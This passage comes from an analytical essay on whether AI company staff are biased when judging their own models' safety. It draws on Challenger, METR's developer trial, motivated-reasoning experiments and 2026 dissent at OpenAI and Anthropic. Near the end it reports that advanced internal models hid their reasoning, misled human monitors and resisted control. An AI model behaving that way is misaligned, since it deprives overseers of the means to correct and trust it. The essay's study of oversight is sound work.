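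The original researchers had suggested that some replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was suitable. They kept the original numbers but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

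On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was if anything reversed. The gap was about 19 points among less numerate participants and about 2 points among more numerate ones, though this difference could have been due to chance. In a study of 1,000 US adults, Yu and Opfer found the effect when they sorted people by what they already believed about gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that more numerate people treated two invented studies more even-handedly, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that matched their attitudes.

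The fear that clever people are the most biased therefore has weak support. But the larger study doesn't show that skill removes bias either. Although more numerate participants made fewer errors, the 9.3-point gap across the five topics was about the same at every level of numeracy. If AI experts are like these participants, their estimates will be more accurate than a novice's and will still lean towards the answer they want.

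AI company staff may differ from these participants, who were members of the public with no special knowledge of the topics and little reason to work hard on the problem. The problem also had a correct answer that anyone could reach by comparing two percentages. An AI employee has much more reason to get the answer right, but no calculation would settle the hardest safety questions.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tried to reduce the bias by making the problem easier. They asked people in the UK a politically divisive question, whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had affected support for Islamic extremism. The bias fell only slightly when they explained how to do the calculation, but substantially when they added the percentages to the table people were shown. This is a reason for an AI company to decide how staff will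 calculate and present a test's results before anyone sees them, so that less depends on what each expert chooses to work out. Doing so would help with tests that produce clear numbers, but much less with a judgment such as whether a model would resist human control.

### Judges who set their politics aside

AI safety staff have experience of a particular kind of problem, which may protect people against bias better than a general skill like numeracy does. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 sitting US judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to interpret two statutes, one about littering and the other about disclosure. They designed the problems to provoke unconscious political bias.

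Members of the public interpreted the statutes in ways that fitted their cultural values. Judges with opposing values mostly agreed on the answers, and so did lawyers. The judges resisted bias only in legal reasoning. On questions such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, they were as divided as one would expect members of the public to be. Law students, who had some training but little experience, were only modestly less biased than the public.

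Kahan and colleagues attribute this to professional judgment, a trained habit of noticing the features of a case that matter to the law and ignoring the rest. Judges acquire it over years of applying the same kinds of rules, alongside other lawyers who have learned to read cases the same way.

Parts of AI safety work may allow a similar habit to develop. Someone who tests whether users can get past a filter learns quickly whether an attack worked, and can practise on one model after another. But the profession has had little time to form. Anthropic's median employee has been there about nine months, by one estimate. If that is roughly right, many of its staff resemble the law students more than the judges, although some will have gained experience elsewhere. Experience may not help much on the gravest questions, because there are still too few decided cases to learn from. The chemistry specialists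 who rated Mythos 5.1 so differently had plenty of training in chemistry but no shared way of judging how much help a model gives.

The judges also faced a temptation that was easier to resist, since nothing suggests that their income or their employer's success depended on how they read a littering law. Because they had opposing politics, political bias would have shown up as disagreement between them. Staff at an AI company mostly share an interest in the same verdict, so they could all be biased and still agree.

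### How NASA's engineers and managers rated the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

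The engineers' estimates were much closer to the shuttle's actual record. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the program in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the shuttle, about 1 in 68. The engineers had some hindsight, because Feynman interviewed them after the accident, but the record of earlier rockets already suggested a high risk. Louis Ullian, the launch site's range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100.

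Both groups worked for the same programme and depended on its survival, so that interest alone can't explain a thousandfold difference. The case seems to suggest that closeness to the technology protects against bias, since the people who worked on the hardware were the ones who took the danger seriously. But estimates for the shuttle's main engines complicate this.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
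|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they were more than thirty times as optimistic as NASA's engineers at Marshall and at least a hundred times as optimistic as the independent adviser. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 missions of 500 seconds each, and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. That gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine on each mission, twenty times Rocketdyne's figure, before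 counting the problems that engineers already knew about.

Of the engineers, those closest to the product were the least cautious. This could be because they were attached to their own work or because Rocketdyne was selling the engines to NASA. The figures were also rough, some came from informal conversations, and one engine isn't enough to establish a rule. AI company staff resemble Rocketdyne's engineers more than Marshall's because they work for the company that makes the product.

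The managers may not have been biased at all. Feynman offered two explanations for their figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of the shuttle's perfection so that funds would keep coming, which would be misreporting. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, which would be at least partly ignorance rather than bias. AI companies face the same danger when different people run the tests and approve the release. The testers' expertise then protects the decision only if their doubts reach whoever makes it.

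The accident gives a clearer example of people using technical reasoning to support the answer they wanted. Rubber seals, called O-rings, were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights the gas had eroded some of them, which the design did not allow for. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the loss that an experiment had shown would make a seal fail. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam has cracked a third of the way through. That bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

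NASA also had a mathematical model that predicted how much of a seal would erode. Its makers had fitted a curve to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible even if the rest of the model was right. Feynman saw little wrong with building such a model, and thought the mistake was "believing the answer". Someone without engineering training couldn't have made either argument, and might have noticed only that the seals were burning.

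Standards for the engines slipped in a similar way. The FAA counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing in the shuttle's blades, NASA counted only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. Inspectors could look for cracks between flights and replace the blades, and Feynman accepted that this might be safe. But the change suited the launch schedule, and he thought NASA knew too little about how fast the cracks grew to rely on inspections. AI staff who find that a test was badly designed also have to decide whether to change what counts as failing it. They may well be right to change it, but a company could guard against slipping standards by asking someone who doesn't know the result to approve the change.

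Feynman found one part of the programme where standards had not slipped, the testing of the shuttle's flight software. A group separate from the programmers did the testing, and it took what he called an "adversary attitude" to the programmers' work. It treated any error as very serious and traced the cause. It had found unexpected errors only about six times in the software's history. The testers worked for the same programme as the programmers, but their job was to find faults in code that other people had written.

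The software testers' success fits Moore and colleagues' finding that people lean towards the side they are given, since the testers' job was to find faults. AI staff who try to break through a model's filters have a similar role. The testers also had clear standards, because a program either did what it should or didn't. Even so, NASA's managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests, so an adversarial team inside an organisation still needs someone to protect it.

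### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experts can also be badly wrong about their own work when they have no obvious stake in the answer. METR ran a trial in early 2025 to measure how much AI tools helped experienced software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on established software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

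Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI than they would have without it.

This is evidence of poor calibration, meaning that people's estimates don't match what happens. It isn't evidence of financial bias, because Becker and colleagues didn't vary what anyone stood to gain and had no reason to think the developers would profit from a favourable answer. The developers may have found the work easier with AI and mistaken less effort for less time. They also never did the same task both ways, so nothing in their daily work would have corrected them. Their deep knowledge of the projects didn't help, because they had to judge the effect of the tool.

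The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial appeared to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less. Both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which distorted the comparison. Later tools probably did speed people up, but that doesn't make the original developers' impressions any more accurate.

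AI company staff have to make this judgment when they assess whether a model could dangerously accelerate AI research. If they overestimated its help as the developers did, they would make the model look more dangerous, so the error would favour caution. Experts' mistakes therefore don't always serve their employer, but they could still distort the verdict. METR has criticised companies' reliance on staff surveys for this kind of question. A company would get a better answer by timing a sample of tasks with and without the model than by asking its experts how much faster they feel it makes them.

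## Whether catastrophic stakes make people judge more carefully

An AI company employee who wrongly calls a dangerous model safe could die from the mistake, along with her family and everyone else. The software developers in METR's trial lost almost nothing by misjudging their own speed, and auditors are in no physical danger when an audit fails, as Phar-Mor's did.

This is probably the best argument against treating AI staff like auditors. A professional can afford a slanted judgment when she gains from the slant and other people pay for the error. If the error might kill her, no salary or shareholding is worth it, and she has every reason to want an accurate answer. The argument needs four things to be true:

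1. Staff believe that a wrong verdict could kill them.
2. Each person's judgment affects the outcome enough to make accuracy worth her trouble.
3. People in danger want the truth more than they want reassurance.
4. People who want the truth more get closer to it.

The argument that catastrophic stakes make people judge more carefully applies only to the gravest risks. Some staff believe that AI could kill them, but most safety verdicts have nothing to do with human extinction. If a model helps criminals defraud pensioners or shut down a hospital abroad, the tester who approved it, much like an auditor, will almost certainly be unharmed.

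The argument that catastrophic stakes make people judge more carefully is also partly circular, because the danger can only motivate someone who believes in it. The employee whose judgment most needs checking has already persuaded herself that a catastrophe is out of the question, so the threat won't make her check her reasoning.

### What accuracy is worth to one employee

The argument is also weaker because private stakes differ from collective ones. Society would lose an enormous amount from a wrong verdict, but an employee's motivation depends on how much she can expect to lose personally through her own mistake.

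Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee values her own life at $10 million and that wrongly calling a model safe carries a 1 per cent chance of killing her. If she alone made the decision, the mistake would cost her $100,000 on average. But if she is one of many people who contribute, and her judgment determines the decision 1 time in 1,000, her expected cost is $100. For a member of a small release committee whose judgment determines it 1 time in 5, the expected cost is $20,000.

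The same discount applies to her shares, because her verdict can affect the share price only if it affects the decision. It doesn't apply to a quarrel with her colleagues, because if she says the model is dangerous, she has the quarrel whether or not anyone acts on her warning. The table assumes that she owns $10 million in shares, that a delay would cut their value by 2 per cent, as in the earlier break-even example, and that she would pay $1,000 to avoid the quarrel.

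| How often her judgment settles the matter | Expected cost to her of wrongly saying "safe" | Expected loss on her shares from saying "delay" | Cost of the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | $100 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 1 time in 5 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| Always | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 |

The quarrel matters more to the junior employee than her shares and the risk to her life combined, but it hardly matters to the committee member. Sharing the danger therefore gives senior people a much stronger reason to be accurate than it gives the testers, although the committee depends on the testers' reports.

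Competition reduces these expected losses further. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, stopping this one removes only part of the danger. If half the danger would remain, the expected loss from wrongly saying "safe" falls by half in every row.

Economists have made the same point about voters. Akerlof (1989), in *The Economics of Illusion*, argued that a single voter has almost no effect on public policy and so has almost no incentive to use information without bias. Bryan Caplan later developed a similar idea under the name "rational irrationality". He suggests that people get satisfaction from some beliefs whether or not they are true, and that they indulge in those beliefs more when being wrong harms them less. A shopkeeper who misjudges what his customers will pay loses money, so he corrects himself. If he votes on a mistaken view about foreign trade, the country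 may be poorer, but his vote made practically no difference, so he has little incentive to correct the view.

Caplan describes voters who are confident and resent being contradicted because they enjoy the belief itself. This differs from the more familiar idea that voters are ignorant because learning about politics isn't worth their time, since ignorant people should be unsure and easy to persuade. An AI tester is certainly not ignorant, but Caplan's idea could still apply to her. That depends on whether she holds beliefs she would be sorry to lose, such as the belief that her team's safeguards work, and whether keeping them harms her personally.

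The calculation counts only the employee's own life, but most people care at least a little about others. Suppose she would give up just $1 to save a stranger. If the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, a wrong verdict costs her another $80,000 on average, even if her verdict decides the outcome only 1 time in 1,000 (8 billion × 1 per cent × 1/1,000). Even this small amount of altruism outweighs everything else in the first row of the table.

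This reply may well be right about many AI company staff, but it changes the argument. The employee's motive for accuracy is now her concern for other people, which she would have even if she were safe herself. Altruism also doesn't guarantee careful thought. In Caplan's account, voters mostly want what is good for their country but still hold mistaken beliefs about how to get it, because they enjoy meaning well but don't enjoy checking their beliefs.

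### Fear as a reason to believe the model is safe

Dread is another burden that the employee bears in full. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance of dying in the next ten years feels afraid at night whether she sits on the release committee or has no influence at all, and deciding that the danger is small would relieve that fear immediately. Because denial is more comforting when the danger is worse, we can't assume that people in danger want the truth.

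George Akerlof and William Dickens built an economic model of this in 1982. In the usual model of job risk, described in *Behavioral Economics and Research on Workplace Injuries*, perfectly rational workers weigh the danger and accept it in return for higher pay. The workers in Akerlof and Dickens' model also take dangerous jobs for higher pay, but then dislike thinking of themselves as people who do dangerous work. They come to believe that the job is safe, so they don't buy available safety equipment, according to a summary by FEE, an American foundation for economic education.

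Suppose a worker has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an injury that would cost her $50,000, or $500 a year on average. Equipment that removes the risk costs $200, so buying it would leave her $300 better off. But she had already been in the job for some time before the equipment existed, and believing it safe spared her fear that she would have paid $400 a year to avoid. The belief was worth having then. If she can't easily drop it once the equipment is available, she will see no reason to spend the $200.

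The model assumes that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs persist once adopted. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, because a worker who could revise her belief as soon as the equipment became available would buy it and be both safe and unafraid. At an AI company, the equivalent of the equipment would be a better test or a few more months of work on safeguards. An employee who decided the risk was tolerable when she took the job several years ago may not see the need for either.

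Evidence on real workers fits the model less well. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) reports that earlier research had found that workers in more dangerous industries thought their jobs were more dangerous. This doesn't rule out denial, because everyone could be underestimating the risk by the same proportion. But an article in the magazine Regulation (1991) reports a more direct test at four major chemical plants, where the workers' estimate of their accident risk equalled the published accident rate, so they apparently weren't in denial about it.

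According to the article, workers are probably less aware of health risks than of immediate dangers. They see accidents happen to their colleagues, but when a disease takes twenty years to appear, they have little evidence to correct a comforting belief. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like the risk of disease, and staff have no published rate to compare their estimates with.

### How denial could spread among colleagues

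The worker in Akerlof and Dickens' model deceives herself alone, but the economist Roland Bénabou has modelled how denial spreads through a group. Everyone in his model receives the same bad news about a joint project and can either face it or explain it away. Those who face it have to live with the prospect of what is coming, and how bad that is depends on what the others do.

Suppose an AI employee sees worrying test results. She expects 10 units of harm if her colleagues take the results seriously and slow down, and 100 if they ignore the results and press on. Facing the truth causes her dread, which harms her by a tenth of the harm she expects. Denying the problem harms her by 5 units, because she then misses the chance to reduce the danger herself. If her colleagues are realistic, she faces the truth, because 1 unit of dread is less than 5. If they are in denial, the same evidence would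 cause her 10 units of dread, so she joins them in denial.

Denial is contagious in this model only when other people's denial makes things worse for you. If a colleague's misplaced confidence helped you, perhaps because she worked harder on something useful, bad news would be easier to bear and you would have less reason to ignore it. A frontier AI company facing a dangerous AI system seems to meet the condition for contagion, since confident colleagues would keep building it. The model also implies that realism and denial spread from leaders to the people below them, because leaders' actions most affect everyone else's prospects.

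Resigning doesn't protect an AI employee from a global catastrophe in the way that selling protects an investor from a crash. In Bénabou's model, this gives an employee who fears a catastrophe one more reason to stop thinking about it. But in the model, people can relieve dread only by changing their beliefs. Many people who are frightened of AI have tried to relieve their dread by working on the problem, and some joined AI companies for that reason.

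Both models are arguments about what could happen under certain assumptions, not evidence that anyone at an AI company is in denial.

### Experiments with shocks and lost money

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people under threat see what they want to see. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam looked at a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt could bring an electric shock. If that tilt appeared, they had a one in three chance of being shocked within the next eight seconds, at a strength they had rated between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and the researchers paid them for accuracy.

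Participants correctly identified 72.3 per cent of the harmless patterns and 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. In three online experiments, the researchers replaced the shock with a loss of money and found gaps of about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all four experiments, with 1,114 participants, accuracy averaged 78.1 per cent for harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent for dangerous ones. The gap was larger when the pattern was harder to make out.

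Participants differed a good deal. Most showed some wishful thinking, but some leaned towards pessimism, and a person's tendency in one half of the trials partly predicted their tendency in the other half. So a company with several people judging the same risk might have both natural optimists and natural pessimists, although it would need to know which were which.

When the researchers raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, people said they felt more anxious, but the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. The presence of a threat seemed to matter more than its size, so we can't assume that the risk of human extinction would produce far more denial than the risk of a small loss.

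In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers presented identical payments as either possible losses or possible gains. Participants who thought about losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while those who thought about gains were pessimistic by about 5 points. Engelmann and colleagues also report that a later study failed to replicate the wishful price predictions in Mayraz's experiment and found the opposite tendency. An employee who owns shares may therefore be biased less by the hope of getting richer than by the fear of losing what she already has.

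These threats were close and familiar, and participants faced them alone. An AI catastrophe is distant, unfamiliar and shared. People might fear it so little from day to day that they have no anxiety to relieve through wishful thinking, but then it wouldn't make them more careful either. However, the evidence in AI safety is far more ambiguous than in any of these experiments, and ambiguity made wishful thinking easier.

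The biggest difference is that the participants could do nothing about the shock. Believing that a pattern was harmless cost them a little money and gave them some peace of mind. An AI employee who accepts that a model is dangerous may be able to delay its release and so prevent the harm she fears. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether a chance to avert the bad outcome reduces wishful thinking. Until somebody does, their results apply best to employees who feel they can't influence the decision.

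### Paying people more to be right

Wanting the truth more may not help a sincere employee judge more accurately. Engelmann and colleagues varied how much they paid for correct answers, in some experiments by a factor of 200. In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with a 10 pence bonus and 17.0 points with an £8 bonus. People offered more money took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments their answers were no better.

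The fourth experiment differed from the others because effort could improve accuracy. Participants saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to say which colour was in the majority, long enough to count at least some of them. The 9 per cent who said they always counted showed no significant wishful thinking and were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who never counted. The larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, but money made people less biased only when it led them to collect better evidence.

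In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much higher rewards. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people often get wrong, first without a bonus and then with one. The bonus was 130 shillings (about $1.30) for some students and 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median student's monthly income, for others.

The students who could win the large bonus spent about 39 per cent longer on each question than those offered the small one. They did significantly better only on problems with a tempting wrong answer that a moment's thought can rule out. (For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.) They got about 48 per cent of these problems right, compared with 38 per cent for students offered the small bonus. On the other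 problems, any improvement was small enough to be chance. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted that the large bonus would improve performance by about a quarter.

One of the problems on which higher stakes didn't improve answers resembles a question that safety staff face. One per cent of women screened at 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and for 9.6 per cent of those who don't. The task is to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so the answer is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8 per cent. Only about one student in ten got close on this form of the problem, and the answers tended to be much too high, even with a month's income at stake.

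The arithmetic is the same if the women are AI models, the cancer is a hidden tendency to work against the developers, and the mammogram is a safety test. Someone who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the background rate won't work it out just because her life depends on it. Enke and colleagues think the difficulty is often finding the right way to look at a problem, which extra effort doesn't easily provide.

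However, the experiment was about ordinary mistakes. The students had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so it doesn't show whether high stakes reduce motivated reasoning. They also worked alone for a few minutes, while AI company staff can spend weeks on a question and ask colleagues who know statistics. And although a month's income is a lot of money, it is a smaller stake than people's lives.

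Together with the dot-counting result, this gives the shared-fate argument some support. Staff who fear for their lives have a strong reason to build better tests, which can leave less room for wishful thinking. This should help most with questions that more work can settle, such as whether a filter stops a known type of attack. It should help less with whether a more capable model would resist human control, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

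### Mortgage professionals who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, thousands of people on Wall Street worked in securitisation, packaging mortgages into bonds and selling them to investors. Many critics later assumed that these people knew house prices were about to collapse and carried on for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what the same people did with their own homes.

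They sampled 400 mid-level managers, mostly from the attendance list of a securitisation conference in early 2006, and traced their homes through public property records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who followed large companies outside house-building, and for 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. If the securitisation managers had known that house prices were going to fall, they should have sold houses between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

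In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They were also no quicker to sell. By the end of 2010, the managers' trading had left them about 3.8 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. The analysts' trading had left them 2.0 points worse off. Managers on the selling side of the business, who might have been expected to know how bad the mortgages were, did worse than those on the buying side.

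The discount for private stakes doesn't apply here, because each manager decided alone whether to buy a house, paid for it and took the loss when the price fell. The managers also worked closer to the mortgage market than the analysts did. They seem to have believed in what they sold, like the Canadian advisers who held the funds they recommended, and a large personal stake in being right didn't keep them from misjudging it. This is the strongest evidence here against the shared-fate argument.

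This evidence still has gaps. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing in another way, though this was difficult and expensive. The managers weren't subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of the subprime loans in their bonds. Rising pay might also explain some of the buying. Managers who bought in 2004 to 2006 earned about $92,000 more, on average, than those who bought in the previous four years. For the analysts, the difference was about $58,000. But the managers sold many of these homes in 2007 to 2009, which suggests they expected the good years to last.

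The researchers also accept that a perfectly rational person with the managers' information might have missed the bubble. In that case the managers were unlucky, not biased, although this wouldn't explain why they bought more than the analysts. The managers could have entered the business because they were already optimistic about housing, or become optimistic by working in it.

The housing crash resembles an AI catastrophe in that the managers had little experience of anything like it. Cheng and colleagues mention accounts of prominent traders who didn't believe that house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But a bad house purchase can't kill anyone, and the managers had no particular reason to be frightened when they bought. Many AI company staff have spent years reading and arguing about how their work could end in disaster, while nobody in the study had a comparable warning.

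### Too much caution

High stakes can also make people overestimate the risk. Suppose a careful outsider would put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. An employee who can't stop imagining the catastrophe may put it at 1 in 100, and then treat every ambiguous test as confirmation. Her error is as much a bias as an optimist's. It could delay a model that would have helped doctors or the people who defend computer networks, and if it happens often, her colleagues may stop listening to her warnings.

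An employee can be very cautious about a catastrophe without exaggerating its probability. If it would kill 8 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, and most people would accept a long delay to avoid that. An employee who thinks this way is cautious because of a low tolerance for risk rather than a biased estimate of it.

Some experimental evidence supports genuine pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues asked participants whether they tended to expect the worst and imagine what could go wrong, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism because it protects people from disappointment. Those who did showed somewhat less wishful thinking, though the link was clear only among people who had found the instructions easy to follow. The slight pessimism among people thinking about gains may have been hedging, since guessing that they had seen the disappointing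 pattern meant they could at least hope for the accuracy bonus if they were right. A safety researcher who warns about a model similarly protects her reputation, because people remember an expert who missed a disaster for longer than one who predicted a disaster that never came.

The students in Nairobi who overestimated the chance of cancer made the same kind of mistake without being afraid. A team that forgot how rare dangerous models were would overreact to a failed safety test, even if everyone on the team owned shares in the company.

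At an AI company, colleagues are a natural check on overcaution. An employee who exaggerates a danger delays a release they want, so they have a strong incentive to look for errors in her argument. They have much less reason to look if she underestimates the danger, because that mistake doesn't delay the release.

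## Internal dissent and what it shows

An employee who still thinks a model is dangerous after arguing with colleagues may take her objection outside the company. Dissent can correct a safety verdict and show the public what staff believe, but it doesn't always do both. If a tester raises a doubt in a meeting and her team fixes the problem, the verdict improves but the public doesn't hear about her doubt. If she resigns in protest, millions of people may learn what she thinks, but she won't be there to object to the next model.

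Critics who expect AI company staff to be biased towards judging their own models safe have to explain why some staff have publicly said the models are unsafe, including a few who lost a great deal by doing so.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

Until 2024, outsiders could learn little from the silence of people who had left OpenAI. The company had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and had tied these to their shares, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

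In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about the dangers of advanced AI. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

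OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Jacob Hilton, a signatory and former employee, credited the company for changing its exit terms but thought employees might still fear that it would fire or sue them.

### The protests of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Signing it was hardly dissent. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that both companies officially endorsed the statement and that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down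 yet.

Jacob Coxon gave up more to protest. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

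Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. A general warning like that may do him little harm at Anthropic. But he also said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. That statement is more awkward for his employer, so it is better evidence of what he really thinks.

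Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. If so, the resignation proves little about bias, because Coxon and Amodei may estimate the danger similarly and differ over whether a company should run the risk. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. His job was training models, so his resignation is only indirect evidence about the people who assess them.

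About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

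The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been using the account for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove her access. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's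 models to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have been enforcing ordinary rules on confidential information, as an audit firm would. But if, as the letter describes, the company was still writing its rules during the investigation, the three could have broken one without knowing it.

The effect on the people still at OpenAI may be much the same either way. Employees who are unsure what is allowed will avoid even some things that are, and talking to outside evaluators is one of the main ways staff can get a wrong verdict corrected. The three former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI kept METR among the assessors it named in November, but on terms that fall well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised.

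Later that month, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or misled their human monitors about it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

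OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company had released the models in question, so the staff who had doubts were not yet contradicting an official verdict. Employees told Mills they feared that executives might choose profits over safety in a future verdict.

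### What one objection is worth

As an invented example, suppose that one in ten new models is unsafe, and that an employee endorses 95 per cent of the safe models she assesses and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. An equally informed person with no stake would endorse only 20 per cent of the unsafe ones, so the employee is badly biased.

Suppose an employee judges 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. She endorses 855 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones, so 60 of her 915 endorsements are wrong. Her endorsement therefore lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10 per cent to about 6.6 per cent. She objects to the other 45 safe models and 40 unsafe ones, so her objection raises that chance to 40 in 85, or about 47 per cent.

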